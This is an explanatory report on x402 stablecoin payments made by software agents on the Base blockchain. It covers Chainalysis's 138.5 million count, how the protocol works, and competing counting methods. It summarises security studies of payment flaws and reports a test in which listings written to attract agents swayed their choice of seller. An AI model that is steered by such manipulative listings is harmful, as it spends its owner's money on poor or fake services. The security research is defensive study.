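# AI agent payments on the Base blockchain: the Chainalysis count of 138 million

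## What Chainalysis reported

Cumulative payments on the Base blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services, rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to about 138.5 million by the end of September 2026. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis published this count on 14 October 2026. It interpreted the rise as growth in agentic commerce, meaning purchases paid for by an AI agent rather than a person. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives the starting figure, and *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the final one.

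Chainalysis's figure of 138.5 million is the number of payments, not their dollar value. A separate study counted 136.7 million payments on Base, worth about $44.1 million in total, or some 32 cents each, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026). Across Base, Solana and other blockchains, x402 has handled more than 165 million payments worth a little over $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Chainalysis report.

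### A two-cent purchase

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose someone asks one to plan a bicycle tour for Saturday, and its route crosses a mountain pass. The agent needs the latest rain reading for the summit, which a weather service sells for two cents. A human customer would open an account, enter a card number and probably end up with a monthly subscription. A card suits the agent badly because the fixed processing fee, which the crypto trading firm Keyrock estimates at roughly 30 cents per transaction, is about fifteen times the price of the reading.

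The agent pays from a wallet instead. A wallet is a blockchain address, which works rather like an account number, and the secret key needed to spend from it. Anyone can create one without giving a name, and one person or company can hold thousands. The cyclist, or more often the developer who built the agent, has put five dollars of a stablecoin into this one. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its price equal to one unit of an ordinary currency. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues at one US dollar.

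The two cents move on a blockchain, a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers. Base is a low-cost blockchain started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and built on top of Ethereum, a larger and older one. Base sends transactions to Ethereum in batches, which spreads the cost over many users.

x402 ties the payment to the web request. The agent asks the weather service for the reading, the service answers with a price and an address, the wallet signs a payment of two cents, and the service sends the reading. Nobody approves the purchase by hand. The protocol takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments, as the card network Visa recounts. The code then lay largely dormant for want of a payment system behind it, according to the digital-asset firm Galaxy, until Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025.

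Afterwards, anyone can look up the payment on Base and see the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. The ledger doesn't include the rain reading, and nobody can tell from the transfer alone whether an AI model decided to buy, a simple script ran on a timer, or a person clicked a button. Chainalysis built its count from records like these, and the researchers who dispute its interpretation use the same public ledger.

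### The report and its main results

Chainalysis called the report *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. The 2024 edition of its yearly "Geography of Cryptocurrency" report had a section on North America, where the main news was the approval of exchange-traded Bitcoin funds. Chainalysis estimated crypto activity in the region that year at $1.3 trillion (Fortune, 2024). The total value ever sent through x402, on all blockchains, is about 0.004% of that amount.

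The 138.5 million figure is broader than the title suggests, as it covers x402 payments on Base generally, including payments from wallets that Chainalysis places in China. The connection to North America is the argument that the United States is becoming a centre for such payments. On this point, Ishtiaque reports that Chainalysis singled out two American companies, Coinbase and Circle.

Besides the total, the report has several results on how people fund and use the wallets:

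- More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.
- Payments above one dollar nevertheless made up 95% of the money by early 2026, against 49% a year earlier.
- The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.
- About nine in ten of the active wallets that qualified for the measure took in a further deposit within 30 days, against some 71% a year before, as Grigera Naón reports.

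The first two results are consistent because the number of payments and their total value are different measures. A hundred two-cent payments total two dollars, and a single fifty-dollar purchase is worth 25 times as much. Very small payments therefore make up most of the headline count, while a small number of larger ones make up most of the dollar total.

Chainalysis also divided the payments by type of service and by country. According to FintecDaily, wallets that Chainalysis places in the United States made 88.1% of the payments for inference, which means running an AI model to get an answer. They made 23.2% of the payments for data and search. Chinese wallets made 46.7% of the payments for financial intelligence and market data, and about 90% of those for code auditing. Most of the code auditing payments went to one service, AgentLISA, which checks blockchain programs for security flaws.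 A blockchain address doesn't show its owner's country, so these shares depend on how accurately Chainalysis assigns wallets to countries.

The Chinese share of inference payments was only 0.1%. Chainalysis attributed this to "AI nationalism", meaning that Chinese developers can use capable domestic models such as DeepSeek for free and have little need to pay a foreign company for each answer. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), which Chainalysis posted a month later, describes a shadow market that helps Chinese AI companies get around American export controls and takes cryptocurrency among other forms of payment. Some Chinese customers may therefore be using American models without paying through x402.

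### Jardine's reading and forecast

Chainalysis treated x402 payments as agent payments. Grigera Naón reports that it centred the research on x402 because Coinbase had built the protocol for commerce between agents. That purpose makes x402 a sensible place to look for agents, but it cannot establish that an agent made any particular payment, since people can use a protocol for things its designers did not intend.

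According to FintecDaily, much of x402's early growth came from PING, a speculative token that buyers could create only by paying through x402. An earlier Chainalysis analysis, from June 2026, also found signs of ordinary crypto enthusiasts. The x402 wallets it studied held 26 different tokens on average, against 4 in the broader population, and Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* described the protocol's users as still mostly "crypto-native". A wallet used only to buy weather data would need one token, USDC. This does not rule out agents, because an enthusiast may run one from a wallet that holds other tokens, but it does make the payer harder to identify from the protocol alone. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) likewise warned that truly autonomous commerce is harder to establish than payment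 counts suggest.

Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, attributes the growth to how well the technology suits the task. "You have this perfect combination of speed plus low cost to settle," Jardine told Fortune, adding that "true AI-to-AI commerce" would need exactly that. Sam Ragsdale, whose startup is building AgentCash, a service that helps agents pay for data, likewise told Fortune (2026) in March that blockchains were the obvious technology for very small payments on a mass scale. Even Visa, which has a commercial interest in cards, accepts that a fixed card fee would cost far more than the payment itself at these sizes. There is little disagreement, then, that a stablecoin suits a two-cent purchase better than a credit card does. However, Jardine's remark is about what agents would need and does not show how many of them are buying.

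The argument about behaviour relies more on the wallet figures. Owners who fund a wallet, see it spend within minutes and then top it up are probably using it for continuing work rather than a single experiment, which is how Grigera Naón interprets the repeat deposits. That is a reasonable inference, but an automated script with no AI model could also produce regular use.

Jardine also expects the growth to continue as more online platforms take payments from agents. "I would hazard that the trend is likely to be exponential," Jardine said, citing network effects. As more sellers accept x402, owners have more reason to fund wallets, which in turn gives other sellers more reason to accept it.

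Exponential growth means multiplication by the same factor in each equal period, and the published totals allow only a rough check for it. Chainalysis had counted more than 100 million transactions on Base by June 2026, according to Roy's *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. That was more than 66,000 times the total of 1,500 in mid-2025. Between the June report and the end of September, the total grew by less than 39%.

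A slowdown like this is normal for something that started near zero, and it does not refute Jardine. If the total kept growing by 38.5% a quarter, it would pass 500 million by September 2027. But the summer figures also fit a constant rate of about 38.5 million x402 payments a quarter, which would bring the total to roughly 290 million by that date. The cumulative total rises in either case, so payments per month would be a better test.

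The network-effects argument also depends on buyers and sellers being independent of each other. When someone moves two cents between their own wallets, the count rises by one, but no outside seller gains a customer.

### What the three companies gain

Chainalysis's business depends on blockchains being public. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told the US Senate that it supplies banks, businesses and governments with data and tools for investigations, compliance and security (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The products on its website include software that traces funds across blockchains, a service that monitors transactions in real time and another that assesses the risks of a stablecoin. If ordinary companies begin to let software spend stablecoins, more of them will need tools like the ones Chainalysis sells to find out whom that software is paying.

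Coinbase has a more direct stake, since it introduced x402 and started Base. It has since built the protocol into other products, including Agentic.market, and developers who run agents on Amazon's cloud can choose a Coinbase wallet for them. The network fees are currently very small. Keyrock, in a report produced with Coinbase, puts the cost of a stablecoin payment on a blockchain of Base's type at a hundredth of a cent. At that rate, all 138.5 million payments would have brought in about $14,000. Coinbase stands to gain a central position in a market that may become large. It no longer promotes the protocol alone. A foundation for x402 opened under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

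Circle earns interest on the reserves that back USDC, so payments benefit it mainly by giving people a reason to hold the token. USDC accounts for 99.8% of x402 settlement according to Heretic Research, an independent firm that studies crypto and AI, and for 98.6% of x402 payments in Keyrock's count. Even if the whole $50 million had stayed in wallets for a year at 4% interest, Circle would have earned only $2 million. Circle nonetheless presents stablecoins in the Chainalysis report as a way to make machine-to-machine payments that are too small to be worthwhile for card networks.

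All three companies would benefit if readers took the 138.5 million payments as the start of a new kind of commerce. That is no reason to doubt the count, since Base is public and the separate count of 136.7 million came within about 1% of it. But the companies' commercial interest could affect how they interpret the payments, and a competitor with much the same interest, the analytics company TRM Labs, has published a different interpretation. Its report, *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), concluded that most x402 volume is not the work of agents and that much of it is not commerce. In July, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had already examined how much of the protocol's recorded use is authentic.

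## How an x402 payment is made

Three parties usually take part in an x402 payment: a client that requests something, a server that sells it, and a facilitator that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. In the cyclist's case, the client is the AI agent planning Saturday's tour, and the server belongs to the weather service. A seller can do the facilitator's work itself, but then it has to run its own connection to the blockchain. Three facilitators, Coinbase, Dexter and PayAI, together processed about 71% of x402 volume across all networks in mid-May 2026, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security study with the same lead author as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*.

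### From the request to the rain reading

The agent first has to find a seller. It may already have the weather service's web address, or it can search the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. It then sends an ordinary web request for the summit's rain reading, without a user name or password.

The server responds with code 402 and its terms. Under x402's specification, the response describes the item for sale and lists one or more ways to pay for it. Each option specifies a pricing scheme, a network, an amount, a token, the seller's address and a time limit. For the rain reading, the scheme is "exact", meaning a fixed price, and the network is "eip155:8453", the standard identifier for Base. The amount is 20,000, or two cents, because the protocol counts USDC in millionths of a dollar. The response identifies the token by the address of its contract, the program on the blockchain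 that records USDC balances.

For their measurement study of Base, Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 hosts in the Bazaar's Base listings. Only 474 returned a live 402 reply.

The agent's software now prepares a permission to take two cents from its wallet. On Base this permission follows EIP-3009, a standard for tokens on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, the text of the standard, gives it six fields:

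| Field | Meaning | In the rain purchase |
|---|---|---|
| from | Payer's address | The agent's wallet |
| to | Payee's address | The weather service's wallet |
| value | Amount | 20,000, or two cents |
| validAfter | Time from which the permission is valid | The moment of signing |
| validBefore | Time at which it expires | About a minute later |
| nonce | One-time number | A long random number |

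The wallet signs all six fields with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the wallet's address, and changing any field, such as the amount from two cents to two dollars, makes the signature invalid. The signature also covers the network and the token contract, so nobody can take a permission for USDC on Base and use it on another blockchain. The one-time number is random so that an agent can sign several purchases at once. If the numbers had to run in sequence, a payment that reached the blockchain out of turn would fail.

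The sample code in x402's *Migration Guide* does all of this without an AI model. A developer attaches a wallet to a common software library for web requests, and the library handles payment when a server requires it.

The agent repeats its request, this time with the signed permission attached. The server passes the permission to the facilitator, which makes six checks:

1. The payer's signature is genuine.
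2. The wallet holds enough USDC.
3. The amount covers the price.
4. The permission is within its time limits.
5. Its details match the server's terms.
6. A trial run of the transfer succeeds.

Coinbase's facilitator also screens payments against US sanctions rules, according to Base's *Charge for an API*.

If the permission passes, the server prepares the rain reading. Before sending it, the server tells the facilitator to settle the payment. x402's *Facilitator* gives this as the standard order. The facilitator submits the permission to Base and pays the gas, the network's fee for recording a transaction, so the agent's wallet needs only USDC. The facilitator never holds the two cents and cannot send them elsewhere, because the signature fixes the payee and the amount.

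Before moving any money, the USDC contract independently checks that the permission is within its time limits, that the wallet hasn't used this one-time number before and that the signature belongs to the payer. It then marks the number as used, writes a record called AuthorizationUsed to the blockchain and moves two cents to the weather service. Once the network confirms the transaction, the facilitator notifies the server, which sends the agent the rain reading and the transaction's identifier.

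The public record on Base shows the two wallets, the amount, the time, the one-time number and the facilitator's address, which is listed as the sender because the facilitator submitted the transaction. The 402 reply and the web address of the reading aren't in the record because they were sent over the ordinary web. Any other EIP-3009 transfer produces the same kind of record if someone other than the payer pays the gas, so researchers who count x402 payments need another way to identify them.

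None of the facilitator's six checks concerns the rain reading. A facilitator can settle a valid permission even if the seller delivers nothing or the payer also owns the wallet being paid.

### Fixed prices and price ceilings

Under the exact scheme, the price is final once the wallet signs. That works for a rain reading but not for a service whose cost depends on the job, such as an AI model priced by the length of its answer. For these cases, x402 has the "upto" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. In an example from Base's documentation, a buyer authorises up to ten cents and pays four. An EIP-3009 signature can't do this because it fixes the amount. The upto scheme instead uses Permit2, a separate contract that can take any amount up to the signed limit.

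Sellers have hardly used the upto scheme. In a measurement study, Ling and colleagues found 259 resources in the Bazaar that offered it, but 185 of them came from a single address that had never settled a payment on Base. They call the scheme "essentially dead".

A third scheme, batch settlement, is for buyers who make many small purchases from the same seller. According to x402's documentation, the buyer puts money into escrow and sends a signed voucher with each request, showing the total owed so far. The server checks the voucher and responds without waiting for the blockchain. Later it collects on the latest vouchers from many buyers in one transaction. If this scheme became popular, the number of transactions on Base would understate the number of purchases, because a single transaction could settle a hundred of them.

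### Version 2 and the x402 Foundation

Version 2 of x402 came out on 11 December 2025. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) described it in *Introducing x402 V2* as the product of six months of real use. Much of the update tidied the protocol by moving all the payment data into the headers of web messages, renaming those headers and replacing informal network names such as "base" with standard identifiers. The same message format can now describe payments on other blockchains or through banks and card networks. A seller can also name a different payee for each request, which is useful for a marketplace with many vendors.

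Version 2 also laid the groundwork for customers to use a service again without paying again, by proving that they control a wallet that has already paid. The feature for this, Sign-In-With-X, wasn't ready in December, but x402's documentation now includes it. As with batch settlement, one payment on the ledger may therefore represent many uses of a service.

Both versions of x402 use EIP-3009 for fixed-price USDC payments on Base, and facilitators accept both. These payments leave the same kind of record, so a count that runs from 2025 into 2026 doesn't have to separate them by version.

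Control of the protocol has moved from Coinbase to the x402 Foundation. Coinbase and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare announced the plan for the foundation in September 2025. CUNY's *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025) presented it as part of Coinbase's effort to become more than a crypto exchange. On 2 April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced that it was launching the x402 Foundation and that Coinbase was contributing the protocol. A second Linux Foundation (2026) announcement, on 14 July, marked the start of the x402 Foundation's operations. News reports give either April or July as the launch date. The x402 Foundation manages governance and funding, while technical work on the protocol remains open to anyone.

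### Service without payment

The money moves on a blockchain and the rain reading is sent over the web, and no single step completes both. In the standard order, the server does its work before the money arrives and the agent pays before the reading arrives, so each side risks getting nothing in return.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an x402 payment with a card payment. When a shop checks a card, the bank approves the purchase and places a hold on the money, so the shop has a guaranteed period in which to collect it. The facilitator's check in x402 is less useful to the seller because it reserves no money. The buyer's wallet may hold two cents during the check and be empty a second later. The buyer also has less protection, since a settled payment is effectively irreversible and x402 has no equivalent of a chargeback.

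Wang and colleagues tested how well facilitators handle these risks. They derived eight security rules from how the protocol works. One is that a facilitator must confirm that the payment matches the seller's terms. They then built a tool that sends rule-breaking payments to a facilitator and checks whether it accepts them. They used it to test 15 facilitators, which together handle 99% of x402 transactions.

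Every facilitator broke at least one rule. The team counted 49 violations, just over three per facilitator, and traced them to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The most common problems let a customer get a service without paying or let an outsider run up the facilitator's gas bill. Flaws that would let someone steal a facilitator's own funds were rarer but more serious, and some of the largest facilitators had them.

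Two other teams looked more at the sellers' side, and between them found several distinct ways for a seller to lose out. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent more than 25,000 payment requests through 48 set-ups on test blockchains and also examined live services. In their security study, Ling and colleagues examined the official software kits that developers use to add x402 to a service, as well as one company's live system.

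Some servers send the rain reading as soon as the facilitator has checked the payment, without waiting for settlement. This saves the customer some time, and a guide from Monad, another blockchain, shows the steps in this order. But if settlement then fails, the seller isn't paid for the reading. In Li and colleagues' tests, this happened in up to 5.18% of cases with an honest facilitator and in every case with a dishonest one. The 5.18% is the highest rate from a set of experiments, so it doesn't measure how much sellers actually lose.

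Some servers deliver more than once for one payment. In a live test, Li and colleagues received 248 deliveries for a single payment. The specification lists the one-time number in the permission among its protections against reuse. This number stops the USDC contract from moving the money twice, but it doesn't stop a server from delivering twice. To prevent that, the server has to keep its own record of which payments it has already honoured.

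The signature also omits what the customer is buying. It covers only the payee and the amount, so if the weather service sells rain and wind readings at two cents each, a permission signed for one is also valid for the other. Ling and colleagues class this as a protocol flaw because every implementation has it unless the developer adds a check. They found that check missing or inadequate in official kits for several programming languages. The seller still receives two cents in this example, so the direct loss may be small. The signed permission contains more than the ledger's record of the transfer, but it still cannot prove what the payment was for.

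Paid pages can also leak because many sites keep temporary copies of their pages to serve the next visitor faster. Unless the seller marks a paid page as private, the system may store it and give it to people who haven't paid. This happened every time in Li and colleagues' trials with nginx, a common web server program, and they confirmed the same leak on a live content network.

A service that runs AI models has more at stake than the seller of a two-cent reading, because computing costs it money whether or not the customer pays. Ling and colleagues found two ways a customer could leave such a service to cover those costs. Under the upto scheme, the customer could commit the same allowance to more work than it could cover. More generally, the customer could prevent settlement after the work had begun. In the worst cases in their tests, customers could get everything without valid payment.

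Some AI models do hidden reasoning that costs the seller money but doesn't appear in the answer, and a customer can choose questions that require a great deal of it. The same study proves that if the seller charges only for the visible answer, no price can both cover the cost of these questions and be fair to ordinary customers.

No one knows how often customers have exploited any of these faults. Wang and colleagues also examined 119 million x402-related transactions on Base and Solana. About 3% of the gas and fees in that sample went on failed submissions, but a payment can fail for innocent reasons, such as an expired time limit. The researchers therefore treated the figures as signs of risk and did not try to identify attacks. Free deliveries are even harder to detect from the ledger because they may leave no transaction at all.

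### Payment without service

The simplest failure on the buyer's side can happen without a technical flaw. The agent pays two cents, and the weather service crashes or keeps the money without sending the reading. On Base, this payment looks the same as a successful purchase, and Chainalysis's 138.5 million would include both. Nobody can measure from the blockchain alone how often this happens.

A purchase can also fail even when the money reaches an honest seller. Under EIP-3009, anyone who obtains a signed permission can submit it. If a stranger submits it before the facilitator, the two cents still go to the weather service, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the one-time number has already been used. A server that relies on the facilitator's report may then treat the request as unpaid.

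Li and colleagues produced this result with a Permit2 payment on the test version of Base. The payment went through, but the server responded with another demand for payment. The danger is probably smaller in normal use. Ling and colleagues point out that Base has no public queue of pending transactions, so an outsider can't watch one for permissions and would have to obtain a permission elsewhere, such as from a system that handles the web traffic.

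An agent can also pay the wrong seller. In tests, Li and colleagues found that descriptions could easily sway agents choosing among services in a Bazaar-style catalogue. One listing written to attract agents received 71.8% of the selections, and a group of five fake sellers received 60.2%. The resulting payments would be technically valid, but the customer may receive a poor rain reading or none.

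### Attempts to tie payment to delivery

Developers have fixed some of these faults. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the facilitators, and the companies, including Coinbase, acknowledged them and made changes. Li and colleagues also reported theirs to Coinbase.

x402's developers have dealt with one form of repeated delivery on Solana, where a facilitator could report success several times for the same payment. The standard software now remembers each payment for 120 seconds and rejects duplicates. Sellers who settle payments without a facilitator have to build this protection themselves. An optional payment identifier addresses a related problem, as it lets a customer retry a failed request without the risk of paying twice.

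x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension that gives buyers better evidence. The server signs its terms when it asks for payment and signs a receipt when it delivers. The receipt gives the web address of the item, the payer's wallet and the time. A buyer could use both in a dispute or to back up a review. But the receipt proves only that the seller's server reported a delivery, and a seller who takes the money and disappears won't sign one. The receipt goes to the buyer, not the blockchain, so it doesn't help anyone counting payments from the ledger.

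Ling and colleagues propose defences that sellers of AI answers can use against expensive hidden reasoning. In their tests, these cut the reasoning cost per request by 47% and the attacker's leverage from 8.7 to 0.9, while adding 2.8% overhead. The defences don't remove the pricing limit, but they make exploiting it much less worthwhile.

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Five Attacks*, makes a more ambitious proposal that would make payment depend on delivery. It starts from a payment channel, where the buyer locks money on the blockchain and the two sides keep a running balance between themselves, which they settle at the end. An ordinary channel tracks only the balance, so either side can still cheat over the service. A402 adds two things to prevent this.

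The first is a conditional signature. The buyer's side gives the seller an incomplete payment signature, which becomes valid only when someone supplies a particular secret. The second is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. It can prove which program it is running, and even the machine's owner can't interfere with it. The hardware lets the seller complete the signature only by running the request and delivering the result.

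The researchers' prototype took about 350 milliseconds per request and handled up to 2,875 requests a second. Its cost on the blockchain stayed constant regardless of how many purchases a channel carried, while x402's standard scheme needs a transaction for each purchase.

To get these gains, the seller needs special hardware, and everyone has to trust its manufacturer. The researchers also don't address attacks that extract secrets from such chips indirectly, for example by observing them as they run. The buyer has to lock up money in advance, which is reasonable for a customer who wants a reading every hour but awkward for a cyclist who wants just one. In the basic design, a single purchase would take two blockchain transactions, one to open the channel and one to close it, while x402 takes one. The hardware can prove that the weather service ran the right program, but not that the rain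 gauge on the summit works.

A402 would make purchases more likely to end in delivery but harder to study. In its optional privacy mode, buyers deposit money in a shared vault, which combines the results of many channels into one transaction that shows only total balances. Outsiders could then no longer see or count individual purchases as they can on Base.

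## How the payments are counted

No transaction on Base carries an "x402" label. The 402 reply stays off the blockchain, so an analyst has to use the USDC transfer, its AuthorizationUsed record and the submitting address to infer whether a payment went through x402.

Other businesses use the same kind of signed permission. Suppose a customer signs for a $900 bike and the bicycle shop has someone else pay the gas fee. On Base, the sale looks just like the purchase of a rain reading, even though no server replied with code 402. It adds one payment to the count and $900 to the dollar total, as much as 45,000 rain readings.

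Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, reports that a merchant checkout system on Base handled about 169,000 of these signed payments in August 2026, worth roughly $7 million. They made up 1.7% of the signed payments on Base that month but 19% of their dollar value. The $2.6 billion in the title covers five blockchains, and nearly nine-tenths of it went through one Arbitrum contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. Bitquery points out that these transfers have nothing to do with agents.

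### Three possible rules

In their measurement study, Ling and colleagues examined Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, a period of 280 days. They compared three ways of identifying x402 payments:

| Rule | What it includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rule | Every USDC transfer with an AuthorizationUsed record | 140,274,969 | $772.1 million |
| Address rule | Every USDC transfer sent by any address that relayed at least one such payment | – | $42.3 billion |
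| Combined rule | Transfers with an AuthorizationUsed record that one of 30 known facilitators submitted | 136,708,672 | $44.1 million |

The event rule is too loose because it includes the bicycle shop. The address rule fails because the 5,587 addresses that relayed signed payments also handled other transactions, such as moving companies' reserves and sending money through blockchain trading and lending services. Almost all of the $42.3 billion came from those other transactions.

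Ling and colleagues chose the combined rule because requiring an AuthorizationUsed record excludes a facilitator's ordinary transfers, and requiring a listed facilitator excludes signed payments that shops and other businesses handle themselves.

The combined rule excludes about 3.6 million payments that the event rule counts. That is only 2.5% of the payments but 94% of the dollars, because the excluded payments averaged $204 and the remaining ones 32 cents. A headline based on the event rule would therefore overstate the number of x402 payments only slightly, but it could overstate their value many times over.

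### Who is on the list

Anyone can run a facilitator, and no official register exists. Ling and colleagues combined a list from Allium, a blockchain data company, with one from x402scan, an open-source website that tracks x402. The combined list had 30 facilitators, 29 of which appeared in both sources. Only Allium listed the other, Nuwa Protocol, which had handled just 13,236 payments.

The 30 facilitators used 129 addresses. Coinbase had 40 of these and handled 86.9 million payments, or 64% of the total. Coinbase, PayAI, Daydreams and Heurist together handled 95%. Omitting a small facilitator would barely change the count, but it would fall by 23.5 million without PayAI.

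Both lists could still have missed the same facilitator, but the event rule limits the possible error. If every signed payment outside the list was an x402 purchase, the total would rise by only 2.6%. That limit doesn't cover payments through Permit2, the separate contract used for price ceilings, but these were rare. The 11 addresses that advertised the upto scheme had received at most $1,040.63 in total.

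The combined rule can also overcount. If a listed facilitator submits a signed transfer unrelated to a web purchase, the rule still counts it, because the ledger entry looks the same as one for a purchase.

Other researchers use similar lists. Dune, a blockchain data platform, identifies x402 payments by known facilitator addresses and patterns of transfers. It counts USDC and other tokens, covers Base, Polygon and Solana, and adds new facilitators as they appear. Dune's documentation classifies all the payments in its table as commerce between businesses with "high" confidence. That confidence seems too high for a method based mainly on who submitted the transfer.

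Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, used a list of 21 facilitators with 105 Base addresses. They collected the transactions that these addresses sent or their contracts handled, and read the payer, payee and amount from each payment instruction. They counted a payment only if the ledger also showed a USDC transfer with the same three details. For the 30 days before they collected the data on 3 August 2026, they counted 11,641,544 payments worth $639,049.

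Bitquery used the event rule instead and counted 9,698,150 payments on Base in August, worth $35.9 million. The two periods are about a month apart, so the figures shouldn't match exactly, but the payment counts are fairly close while the dollar totals differ by a factor of 56. Ling and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their own rules.

A list can also go out of date. In Bitquery's 58 days of records, the one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled nothing on Base, so an analyst who searched for that label would have found none of the payments. Twenty other addresses, all funded by the same wallet, had submitted nine in ten of the payments. Bitquery couldn't establish who owned these addresses.

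### Duplicates, senders and other blockchains

Even with the right list, an analyst can count the same payment twice. The USDC contract passes each call to a second contract, so the rain purchase can appear in the data as two calls. Bitquery warns that the total doubles if the duplicates aren't removed. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues uniquely identified each payment by its transaction and its position in that transaction's records.

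The facilitator sends the transaction, but the payer is the wallet that signed the permission. In Ling and colleagues' data, 491,587 such wallets paid 116,781 recipients. Counting senders instead would give a mistaken total of 129 customers.

The difference between a "transaction" and a "payment" has mattered less. One blockchain transaction can contain several payments, but Ling and colleagues found an average of only 1.015 in a sample of Base transactions. Using the two words interchangeably therefore causes little error for this period, though the error would grow if batch settlement became more common.

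Solana is harder to measure because its USDC transfers leave no AuthorizationUsed record. Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers where one of 15 known facilitators paid the network fee. This gave 49,477,928 payments worth $9.0 million. They treat these figures as an upper limit and do not add them to the Base total.

Bitquery had no list for Solana, so it counted transfers of a cent or less for which someone other than the payer had covered the fee. It found 869,392 in a single day in August, while Ling and colleagues' total averages about 177,000 a day. Solana may have become busier between the two studies, but Bitquery also acknowledges that its method picks up spam.

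### What is known of Chainalysis's rule

The coverage of Chainalysis's October report doesn't explain how the firm separated x402 payments from other transfers. Grigera Naón explains why Chainalysis studied the protocol, and FintecDaily gives the total.

In coverage of the firm's June analysis, Roy described the total of more than 100 million as transactions by wallets "interacting with" x402. Taken literally, this would include everything else those wallets did on Base, such as trading tokens. A count that broad should be higher than a count of x402 payments alone, but Chainalysis's total is on the low side, so the phrase is more likely a loose description than a counting rule.

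### The published totals

The other totals cover different periods and blockchains. Keyrock's total is about 176 million payments. The headline of a Korean news article, *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐* (채, 2026), gives the same number and a value of $73 million, but no period, blockchain or counting rule.

| Source | Payments | Value | Period | Blockchains | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
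| Chainalysis | 138.5 million | – | To the end of September 2026 | Base | Not explained in press coverage |
| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | AuthorizationUsed record and 30 listed facilitators |
| TRM Labs | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | From May 2025; published 9 September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | Known facilitators |
| Visa | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Identified wash and test activity removed |
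| Keyrock | About 176 million | $73 million | Reported by September 2026 | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | Base | 21 listed facilitators and a matching USDC transfer |

Visa's total is the only one in the table that its publisher presents as adjusted. The data come from Artemis, a blockchain analytics firm that worked with Visa on the research. Wash activity means payments that people make to themselves or to a partner to make a market look busier than it is. Test activity means trial payments, such as those a developer makes to check that a new service works.

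The adjusted total excludes only the wash and test payments that Artemis identified, and Visa's article doesn't explain how Artemis identified them. Any that Artemis missed are still included. Visa notes that the raw totals, which appear in the full joint report, are higher.

FintecDaily gives a total of more than 165 million payments across all blockchains, which doesn't fit these counts well. Subtracting Chainalysis's 138.5 million for Base leaves about 27 million for all other blockchains, but Ling and colleagues had already found up to 49.5 million on Solana alone by June. The two totals may use different counting rules or cover different periods, so the difference between them is a poor measure of activity outside Base.

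TRM's total is also hard to reconcile with the others. Hodge counted payments through known facilitators on three blockchains. Ling and colleagues' counts for Base and Solana, added here only for comparison, come to 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million by 23 June. TRM published 11 weeks later and also included Polygon, but it counted only 12.7 million more payments, with a slightly lower total value. Jin and colleagues found almost 12.7 million payments on Base in 30 days. TRM probably used a shorter list of facilitators or stopped collecting data well before it published.

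### Testing the Chainalysis total

Chainalysis's count of 138.5 million is very close to Ling and colleagues' 136.7 million. Much of that agreement is coincidental, because Ling and colleagues stopped counting 99 days before the end of September.

A separate count averaged about 145,500 payments a day on Base from 1 January to 23 June 2026. At that pace, its total would have grown by 14.4 million to about 151 million by the end of September. That is over 12 million more than Chainalysis reported, so either activity slowed or the two counts follow different rules.

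Payments on Base would have had to slow to about 18,000 a day or fewer over the summer for Ling and colleagues' total to reach only 138.5 million. Jin and colleagues measured 388,051 a day in the month to 3 August, even though their list of facilitators was shorter. Those 30 days alone would bring the total to more than 148 million, so the counting rules must differ.

The available counts also allow a rough estimate of what Ling and colleagues would have found by the end of September:

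- Their own total to 23 June was 136.7 million.
- The next ten days, at their 2026 pace, add 1.5 million.
- Jin and colleagues' 30 days add 11.6 million.
- The rest of August and September, at Bitquery's daily average for August, add 18.1 million.

The result is about 168 million, or 29 million more than Chainalysis's figure. It combines three different rules and assumes that September was like August, so it could easily be wrong by several million.

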